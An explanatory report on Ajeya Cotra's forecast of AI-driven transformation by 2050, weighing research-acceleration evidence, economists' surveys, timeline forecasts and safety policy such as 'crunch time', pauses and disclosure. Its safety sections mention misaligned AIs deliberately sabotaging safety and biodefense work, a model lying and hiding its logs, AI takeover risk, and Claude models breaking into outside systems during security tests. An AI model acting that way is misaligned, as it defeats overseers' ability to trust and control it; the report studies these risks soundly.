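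On those assumptions, a labor speedup that started at 4 would reach 10 after about five months, which fits Cotra's estimate well. But if efficiency grows 2.5 times as fast, as her starting point implies, the labor speedup would have to start at about 6 and grow 27-fold a year. It would pass 100 within a year, and nobody reports anything close to that. So either AI has been driving the acceleration for only a few months, or it accounts for less than a doubling, or ideas get harder to find more slowly than this calculation assumes.

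Cotra notes that her figure agrees surprisingly well with the opinions of Anthropic's staff. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In the spring, staff had estimated a 4-fold speedup, while Kwa estimated 2.5-fold. If staff overestimated by the same proportion in October, the true figure would be about 7.5. A tenfold speedup is possible, but the public evidence fits a lower number at least as well.

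Her conclusion about superintelligence within a year also requires the speedup to keep growing. METR measured a faster pace over one year, which is weak evidence that the pace will keep rising. Under Cunningham and colleagues' test, each one-point rise in the index has to make research about 15% more productive for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. If AI made researchers ten times as productive while the index rose 29 points, the average gain was only about 8% per point, assuming Anthropic's index uses a similar scale. But the effect could be stronger for the newest models, and Anthropic will keep adding chips.

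*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is important if it holds up, and it helped persuade several forecasters to expect powerful AI sooner. But Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks, among other things.

### Google DeepMind's measurements

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its research, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI abilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organizational investment.

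The two findings could both be right. Anthropic may use AI more effectively or have better models. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers suggests the acceleration was weaker elsewhere. But DeepMind's report shows that AI can write most of a leading company's code without visibly speeding up its progress. This is a good reason not to infer much from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code alone.

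Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind sounded much less cautious a month later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). AI may have become much more useful to the company in the meantime, or he may have used the term loosely for any help from AI. He gave no new measurement, so the October finding deserves more weight for the period it covers.

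Cotra's claim doesn't require every company to accelerate, because if one company's AI becomes good enough to automate research, the others will probably copy it or fall behind. But her calculation relies on one company's records, most of which aren't public. The other company that published a measurement found no such acceleration.

### Outside the AI companies

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that AI can now do some intellectual work at the highest level. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the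 next day. A version posted five days after the first was 76,000 lines long.

Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so this result is strong evidence against the idea that AI can only speed up routine work. But Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, so it is not evidence that AI can do research without people. He said Claude "far outpaced" him only near the end.

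Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a proof needs no laboratory, factory or permit, and a computer can check it. Most of what Cotra predicts for 2050 involves physical technology, where experiments take time and success is harder to recognize. Some AI research is also closer to that than to mathematics. On the same day that Alpöge released the proof, METR published its finding that AIs could not design a useful test.

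The economy as a whole shows no sign of a takeoff. Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years.

This figure is evidence against the expectation that AI tools would have transformed ordinary work by now, but it is much weaker evidence about Cotra's sequence. If 10,000 AI researchers each did the work of ten people, that would add the equivalent of 90,000 workers, less than 0.1% of the US workforce. That increase would not be visible in national statistics, even if an intelligence explosion had begun. The statistics would change only once AI did a large share of other people's work, or once robots started to build factories on a large scale, which Cotra does not expect until the 2030s.

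## What do forecasters expect, and how good is Cotra's record?

Forecasts of how much AI will speed up economic growth barely overlap. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin gave a range from an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year to growth of 1,000% a year. The low end would make the economy of 2050 about 8% larger than it would otherwise be. The high end would increase output 60,000-fold in less than five years, as much as it has grown since 10,000 BC.

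Some economists expect less than 0.3 points. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.07 points a year to productivity growth in the near term. It also cites a model by Anton Korinek in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year after AGI.

### Economists on a world with very capable AI

Karger and colleagues ran a survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict things. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

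Respondents forecast US growth twice, first based on their own expectations for AI and then assuming a "rapid" scenario. In that scenario, by the end of 2030 AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks and can do years of research in months or even days, and robots can work in any home or factory. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today.

The table shows the median forecasts of annual growth. The last column runs from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th.

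| Group | Late 2020s | Late 2040s | Late 2020s, rapid AI | Late 2040s, rapid AI | Range, late 2040s, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. That scenario comes close to Cotra's idea of AGI, with capable robots added, but the median economist expects it to raise growth by only one percentage point. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, that extra point would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than it would otherwise be. The economy would then be a little over twice its present size, while Cotra's comparison with hunter-gatherers implies at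 least a 30-fold rise in income per person.

The survey's scenario spelled out what AI could do, so respondents, unlike the DealBook panelists, couldn't assume a milder definition of AGI. They could still assume that people would be slow to use it, and the instructions reminded them that regulation and social norms might cause delays. But the forecasts are for 15 to 20 years after the robots become as cheap and reliable as people, and that is a long time for them to go mostly unused.

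Many economists gave the reasons discussed earlier, such as slow adoption and bottlenecks. Some also allowed for war, social collapse or catastrophes caused by AI, so the 3.5% forecast partly reflects those risks. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they expect very capable AI to have different effects, and less because they expect it at different times. If so, evidence of faster AI progress, such as METR's assessment of Anthropic, won't settle the argument about 2050.

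One weakness of the survey is that only about 3% of the experts invited completed it, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known ones. Another is that its "slow" scenario, which economists gave a 39% chance, already looks out of date for software. In that scenario, AI in 2030 can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. By November 2026, AI could already do about half of METR's tasks that take a person a work week, though those tasks aren't freelance jobs and robotics has not progressed as fast.

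### What a median leaves out

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a monthly survey of experts, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel, known as LEAP, includes computer scientists, economists and people working in AI companies and policy. Bazir reports that its members gave a 32% chance that AI will be a millennium-defining technology by 2040. That is much closer to Cotra's view than a growth forecast of 2.5% is.

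A median forecast near today's growth rate doesn't rule out a "pretty good chance" of an upheaval. Suppose someone sees a one-third chance of 30% growth and a two-thirds chance of 2.5%. Their median forecast is 2.5%, although their probability-weighted average is nearly 12%.

But most economists in the larger survey don't seem to hold this view. Even in the rapid scenario, the typical economist saw only a 10% chance of growth above 7% in the late 2040s. More likely, people find it easier to agree that AI will be historic than to forecast growth to match.

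A few forecasters do give a number. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, a superforecaster who took part in the institute's surveys, predicted that the US economy would grow by 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, which would make it about 260 times as large. His 10th percentile, 11% a year, would make it about 8 times as large, and his 90th percentile, 85% a year, about 220,000 times. His range therefore runs from a very good century's growth in 20 years to more change than Cotra describes.

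LEAP's panelists predicted what share of experts would choose each scenario of AI progress. The institute first reported these shares as probabilities, but corrected the wording after a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote doesn't have a 55% chance of winning.

Bazir reports that LEAP's experts gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or greatly help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2030. This has already happened. Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, with Claude's help about a year after the institute published its first results. This alone doesn't prove the experts wrong, since they gave it a 20% chance, but they did expect such a result to take longer.

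### When will AI take over AI research?

How much growth happens by 2050 also depends on when it starts. Karger and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median forecast for when AI would outperform people at every task was 2047. If they are right, only about three years would remain for the change Cotra describes.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects the start much sooner. It became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that 2027 was their single most likely year and their medians were somewhat later.

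At first, progress was slower than in the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and by August the estimate was 70 to 90%.

That month's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030.

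Their simplest method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so they assume that the part above 1 doubles at regular intervals:

time left = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 in August, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the part of the uplift above 1. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If it doubles every 3.5 months instead, the date is about November 2027. If the uplift in August was only 1.04, which he considered roughly the lowest plausible value, the date moves to spring 2030. Nobody has measured any of these inputs well.

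### The November update

Lifland and his colleagues wrote in August that better methods had made them somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR published an assessment of Anthropic in which it calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the Lifland group's model, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI down. They define this as the point when a company would rather keep only its AIs than only the best human researchers. This is roughly Cotra's parity milestone, which she thought in April might be about four years away. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028.

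They used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
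| Tom Davidson's simple model, if a software explosion is possible | During 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's speedup | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on METR's estimate, Anthropic's data or the opinions of Anthropic's staff. An error in one of these could shift several dates together. METR's estimate and the staff's estimates may also be too high, for the reasons given earlier.

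The earliest date also comes from the least convincing step. The group ran its existing model many times and kept only the runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November, which for Kokotajlo's version means discarding more than 96% of them. If something that unlikely under a model happens, the model may be wrong, and then the remaining runs aren't reliable either. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no strong conclusion. They also found that the forecast date gets later if the runs have to match a speedup of only 1.2 in May.

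In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He agrees that timelines should have shortened, but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He thinks many of them are reacting late to things AI companies had been saying for months. This seems plausible, since METR's report added relatively little public data.

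### Christiano, Erdil and Kokotajlo

Paul Christiano is even more worried about the next year. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he gave about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover within that year at closer to 10% than to 1%.

Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, so he knows the field well. But his forecast is not fully independent of Cotra's. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* notes that he helped with her 2020 forecast and that they were engaged at the time.

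The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. His change of mind is notable because he accepted one of the skeptics' main points. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he said he had spent the last year and a half arguing that AI lacks basic learning abilities and is less productive as a result.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, remains more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, Patel asked him and Kokotajlo how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said 10 to 20%, and Kokotajlo said more than 50%.

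Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about the software loop. Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably automate its own research in 2027, and progress will then accelerate a lot. He expects weaknesses such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly after that. Erdil doubts that AI can keep improving for long on a roughly fixed supply of chips and real data. He doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in a loop that runs through many orders of magnitude.

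Their predictions for 2027 differ enough that the outcome should help show whose forecast is closer to right. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online game store, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which could be too late for Cotra's claim. On one of the slower paths based on Binder's figures, people receive 30 times as many goods about 12 years after AI can do all human work. They would reach that level in 2040 if full automation came in 2028, but not until 2052 if it came in 2040. To reach it by 2050 on this path, full automation has to arrive by about 2038.

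By this arithmetic, it makes little difference to the world of 2050 whether AI automates research in 2027 or 2030. The dates for robots matter more, because the AI Futures Project's milestones cover only work on a computer.

### The 2020 report

In 2020, Cotra put her median date for transformative AI in the early 2050s in *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, a report for Open Philanthropy. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* called the report the most informative forecast of its kind, with some caveats.

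The method starts with an estimate of how much computation the human brain does. Cotra then estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI that does a similar amount, and made alternative estimates from several other comparisons with biology. Finally, she predicted how quickly algorithms would improve, chips would get cheaper and companies' spending would grow, and used those predictions to estimate when someone could afford the training.

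Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, reviewed the report in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He concluded that its premises had held up very well but its date was about 20 years too late. More computing power did drive progress, and Cotra came fairly close on both spending and chip prices. Her main error was expecting the efficiency of algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when it improved by about 200%.

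Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mostly on one paper about image recognition, in which the computing power needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. That is an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress in her model, partly because researchers could aim directly at such a narrow test, but nobody could yet test progress toward transformative AI. She admitted that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

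The error grew because it compounds. Cotra's numbers imply that effective compute grows about 3.6-fold a year, but later data show 10.7-fold growth. A trillion-fold increase takes about 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. John Crox, who graded Davidson's later version of the model, put the newer numbers into it, and its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022, and by October 2025 she expected top-expert-dominating AI in the early 2030s. The milestones differ somewhat, but in about five years her expected start date for the transformation became roughly two decades earlier. Her claim about 2050 depends on that change, because her 2020 median put only the start of the transformation around 2050.

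It is too early to be certain that the 2020 forecast was wrong, since transformative AI hasn't arrived. Alexander also measures it against current expectations, including those of his own co-authors. But the error about algorithms is already visible in the data, regardless of anyone's forecast. The report also gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now favor, so Cotra's forecast was too confident as well as too late.

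### Forecasts for a single year

Cotra did much better in a survey about 2025, which covered scores on five AI benchmarks, four categories of risk, the revenue of three AI companies and public concern about AI. She came third, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Kokotajlo came 41st of the 413 ranked forecasters, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

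Her individual answers were less accurate than her rank suggests. In a review in Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and had greatly underestimated revenue. She predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be earning about $17 billion a year by the end of 2025, but they reached about $30 billion. The median forecaster expected $16 billion.

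In January 2026 she made new predictions, and several have already failed.

| Made in | Cotra's prediction for the end of 2026 | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|
| January | A time horizon of 24 hours | About a work week in November |
| January | AI probably can't write a paper for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal from scratch | Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis |
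| January | A 10% chance that AI research is fully automated | It isn't |
| January | A 5% chance of top-expert-dominating AI | It doesn't exist |
| March | A time horizon of more than 100 hours | Hard to measure |

The long-run trend gave a time horizon of a little under 20 hours, and Cotra raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up. By March, she was guessing more than 100 hours. The latest estimate, though uncertain, is closer to 40, so her March guess may turn out to be too high. It is debatable whether the mathematics paper counts as "from scratch", because Alpöge guided part of the work, but the result is far above the standard she set.

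Cotra underestimated progress in both time horizons and algorithms because she started from older, slower trends. That is a reason to suspect her dates for AI's abilities are still too late, though her forecasts for 2025 benchmarks were mostly too high.

### From one year to twenty-five

Cotra's third place out of 413 suggests that she is good at predicting AI a year ahead, but the survey had only about ten questions, so luck could have changed her rank a lot. Her rank is also poor evidence about whose long-term view is right, because Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected AI to surpass human workers by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

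The 2020 report is a better test for a claim about 2050 because Cotra was forecasting decades ahead. It shows that she can identify what drives progress and still get the date wrong by many years. A 20-year error in the other direction would move the start from the early 2030s to the early 2050s, making her claim false.

None of these forecasts tests whether very capable AI would lead to explosive growth, the step that economists dispute most. The revenue forecasts come closest, and nearly all of them were too low, but the three companies' combined revenue of $30 billion a year is only about a thousandth of US output. The skeptics haven't passed such a test either. Growth in the late 2020s is unlikely to provide a test, because the median economist, AI expert and superforecaster all forecast 2.5%, and Cotra's claim doesn't require faster growth that soon.

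## What would follow for AI safety and policy if she is right?

If Cotra is right, people will have to make the most important decisions about AI before growth figures can show whether she or the economists are right. She thinks the most dangerous period begins when AI takes over AI research, and it could end before robots have built much. Her advice therefore depends mainly on the first part of her sequence. Even if useful robots took decades and 2050 looked fairly ordinary, AI that rapidly improved AI software would still create most of the risks she worries about.

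### Slowing down and speeding up to the same pace

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people's views on AI policy depend heavily on how fast they expect AI to change the world by default. People who worry about catastrophe expect it to overturn society in perhaps five years, a year or even a week, and they want to stretch that to about 10 years. The reasonable accelerationists she meets expect the benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread, and they want to cut red tape to bring that down to 35. Wiblin pointed out that both groups might be happy with about 10 or 20 years.

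Ten years and 35 years are different goals, but they are much closer to each other than one year and 50 years are. Someone who changed their mind about the default speed might therefore have to switch sides on policy without changing their values. Suppose a regulation makes the whole transformation take two years longer. If it would otherwise take one year, people get three times as long to prepare. If it would otherwise take 50 years, they get 4% longer, and everyone waits two more years for new medicines.

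### Crunch time

Cotra calls the period between the automation of AI research and uncontrollably powerful AI "crunch time". She thinks it might last about 12 months by default. At the start, the AIs might not be very dangerous, but there would be a huge number of them and they would be good at research.

Her plan is to move as much of this labor as possible from improving AI to protecting people from the next generations of it. The main kinds of work are:

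- **Alignment:** making sure that AIs, and the successors they help to build, are honest and do what people want.
- **Cyberdefense:** finding and fixing flaws in power grids, weapons systems and other critical software before attackers find them.
- **Biodefense:** detecting new pathogens, developing treatments, and making protective equipment, perhaps with robots.
- **Collective decisions:** helping people to work out what is true, negotiate, and find policies that most of them can accept.

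Each generation of AI would help people control the next one. Cotra says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have some version of this plan. She admits that it sounds crazy to rely on the thing that causes the problem, but she thinks the principle is sound. For example, the police got cars as well as criminals, though society had decades to adjust to cars and would not have that long with AI.

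Cotra would stockpile vaccines and protective equipment before crunch time, because AIs might be excellent at designing a vaccine and still bad at running a factory. Missing AI skills, such as biodefense or moral philosophy, are easier to add late, because AIs that are good at AI research could train other AIs in them.

Charities and governments would also need access to the best AI. Cotra suggested that Open Philanthropy, which then spent over 80% of its grant money on salaries, might someday spend most of it on AI labor. But a company far ahead of its rivals could keep its best models to itself, or computing power could become too expensive. A funder could protect itself against high prices by owning chips or shares in chipmakers. Cotra expects the leading companies to be within about a month of one another when crunch time starts, so they would probably still sell access to their best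 models. But a one-month lead would matter more as progress sped up, and at ten times the old pace it would equal ten months of the old progress.

### How the plan could fail

The plan assumes that crunch time lasts at least six months without drastic measures, that people notice it coming, and that the AIs are useful for more than AI research.

If AI became superintelligent within days or weeks of reaching some level of generality, nobody would have time to respond. Leading models take months to train, which makes this less likely, but a much more efficient way of learning could remove that delay.

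The skills could also arrive in the wrong order. Cotra imagines AIs that are brilliant only at AI research, much as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program, is brilliant only at predicting the shapes of proteins. They might spend six months searching almost blindly for better algorithms and then find one that quickly leads to general superintelligence. Everyone would know it was crunch time, but the AIs couldn't help with anything besides AI research. AI might also become able to design viruses before it was good enough at medicine to stop them.

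Cotra takes some comfort in how much AI safety research resembles ordinary AI research. In October 2025, her friends in the field were already getting large speedups from AI, while it helped her much less with decisions about grants. But METR later found that AIs could not design a useful new test of AI, which is a bad sign because designing such tests is central to safety research.

Misaligned AIs might do the work badly on purpose. Wiblin thought this was mainly a problem for alignment research, but Cotra thought it extended to other work. An AI that wanted to be able to threaten people with a bioweapon would have a reason to sabotage biodefense. It might also sabotage tools that help people think clearly, since they could then realize that it was misaligned. Checking everything the AIs do would slow the work down, but checking less may give them the power to take over. Cotra is fairly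 optimistic that people can get useful work out of early AIs that are not yet vastly smarter than humans.

She thinks the most likely reason the plan would fail is that competition would stop companies from carrying it out. A company might have AI labor equal to 100,000 very smart people and assign only 100 of them to safety. The companies don't say in their plans what share of this labor they would move to safety. A law could require half, but officials would need great expertise to judge what counts as safety research, and an agreement among the companies might violate antitrust law. Cotra would rather the companies raise the share steadily, so they don't have to change direction suddenly at the worst moment.

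Moving AI labor to safety would also slow AI progress, but a rough calculation suggests that a company would have to move nearly all of it to gain much time. Suppose a company with a fixed number of chips would need 12 months to get from automated research to superintelligence. If labor and experiments are equally important, as Cotra assumed in November, then:

time needed = 12 months ÷ √(share of labor × share of experiments)

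The shares are what the company still uses to improve AI.

| Share still used to improve AI | Only labor moves | Labor and experiments both move |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 months | 2 years |
| 10% | 38 months | 10 years |
| 1% | 10 years | 100 years |

Moving 100 workers out of 100,000 would add about four hours. All these figures also assume that no competitor continues at full speed.

### Would a pause be better?

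Cotra thinks a pause is compatible with her plan and hopes for one right before an intelligence explosion, because 12 months is too short. Her plan covers what people should do during the pause. It also allows for a partial pause, since companies could use any share of their AI labor, from none to all, to improve AI.

If there were a clear warning, Cotra would want the transition to take 10 or 20 years instead of one. She would rather move forward slowly than stop for ten years and then jump. She might also go a little further before slowing down, if that produced AIs that were much better at biodefense but still controllable.

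In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible. He doesn't think anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI's help, so many years of slowdown would be necessary. Because the US lead over China is much shorter than that, the two countries would probably need a deal. An early pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, Lifland would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing.

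Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing to 50 isn't enough if you don't know where the edge is.

Dario Amodei wants the industry to slow down, but he rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

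Cotra and Lifland both want a transition that takes many years, but she would wait for a clear warning and he would not. The best argument for his view is that people may not recognize the right moment to pause. In November, Anthropic acknowledged to investors that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration in its own research until afterward. The weakest part of his case is feasibility, because a lasting pause requires rival governments to agree and to check on each other. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* concentrates on domestic law and offers little help with that. In June, however, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, loosely modeled on missile treaties, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

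### What Cotra wants companies to publish

Companies usually publish benchmark scores when they release a model. If a company keeps a better model for its own research, outsiders may not find out until much later. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the scores of their best internal models on a fixed schedule, such as every three months.

She doesn't think benchmarks alone would persuade anyone to raise the alarm, because AIs keep reaching the top score and researchers then write harder tests. She is more interested in the share of code changes that AI mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. Requiring people to approve everything limits how fast research can go, and this share would show how much authority a company had given its AIs. She also wants to know how companies divide human and AI labor between safety and other research, and whether a model has ever lied about something important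 and covered up the logs.

Wiblin suggested that companies could report confidentially to a government agency. Cotra thinks that would be better than nothing, but doubts that an agency with 10 or even 50 people could interpret the data quickly and get everyone else to listen. She compares the alarm she has in mind to the weeks of public argument after Joe Biden's debate performance in 2024. If the data were public, a well-known skeptic such as Narayanan could look at them and publicly change his mind.

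Companies have reasons to resist sharing this data. Signs of fast progress attract imitators, slow progress worries investors, and safety incidents are embarrassing. A third party could combine the companies' data and publish only industry totals, although with so few companies, people might guess whose data were whose. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a similar plan to assess companies one at a time and combine the results into public reports on the whole industry.

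By December 2026, parts of what Cotra wanted existed.

| What Cotra wants | What companies had published |
|---|---|
| Regular scores of the best internal models | Mostly scores at release; METR saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models during one assessment |
| Share of code both written and reviewed by AI | Related figures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Estimates of how much AI speeds up research | Staff surveys and code output at Anthropic |
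| Serious safety incidents | Some voluntary reports |
| Division of labor between safety and other research | Some staff moves at Anthropic, but not the overall split |

Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged, but that figure doesn't show who reviewed the code. Google DeepMind's October figure is closer to what Cotra wants, because it implies that AI handled about 12% of code changes on its own.

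Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. It found no attempt at concealment, so these cases differ from Cotra's example of a model that covers up its logs.

Publishing more doesn't always help outsiders judge the risk. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse. The problem with METR's own November report was instead that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence.

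### Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold

Anthropic has a threshold for automated research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how it plans to handle dangerous AI. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company can reach it in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, doesn't seem close to that. The other is a dramatic acceleration of progress, which has three conditions:

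- AI abilities improve as much in one year as they would in two at the pace without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as in the company's best sustained period without such help.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of this, as opposed to more staff or chips.
- The trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic doesn't have to wait until it has measured the doubling, because the threshold also counts if the company expects it.

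In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, the day after METR published its assessment of the company, Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. Four days later, Anthropic told investors that it had. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

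Anthropic may have crossed the threshold months earlier. In its August risk report, it had put the acceleration at less than twofold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted report, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. Outsiders can't check the November decision either, because Anthropic hasn't published enough of the forecasts behind it.

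The policy doesn't call for a pause at this point. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to watch for suspicious behavior by people and AIs, which it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans more security research, systematic checks of whether its models are aligned, and risk reports that outsiders review. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's October filing to mean that it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. Cotra expects this competitive pressure to defeat the plan.

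Anthropic then took some steps alone. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it would wait 14 days before using a more capable new model for research on improving AI. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic also delayed the next model's main training by at least six weeks, paused the general release of new frontier models, and began moving over 100 more technical staff to safety and security work. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, many of them with its own models, a small example of the cyberdefense Cotra has in mind. But Anthropic gave no figure for how much of its AI labor would go to safety.

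Amodei also proposed that the law require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, along with risk assessments, outside testing and public disclosure of serious incidents. Lifland estimated how much time such waits would gain.

| Measure | Delay until AI research is fully automated | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
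| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

He estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the research continues, though he thinks his model somewhat underestimates the postponement. All these estimates are very uncertain, but even five months is far shorter than the nine or more extra years Cotra would want. A company that waited longer on its own would fall further behind its competitors. According to Parekh, Amodei considers even six weeks a lot, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.
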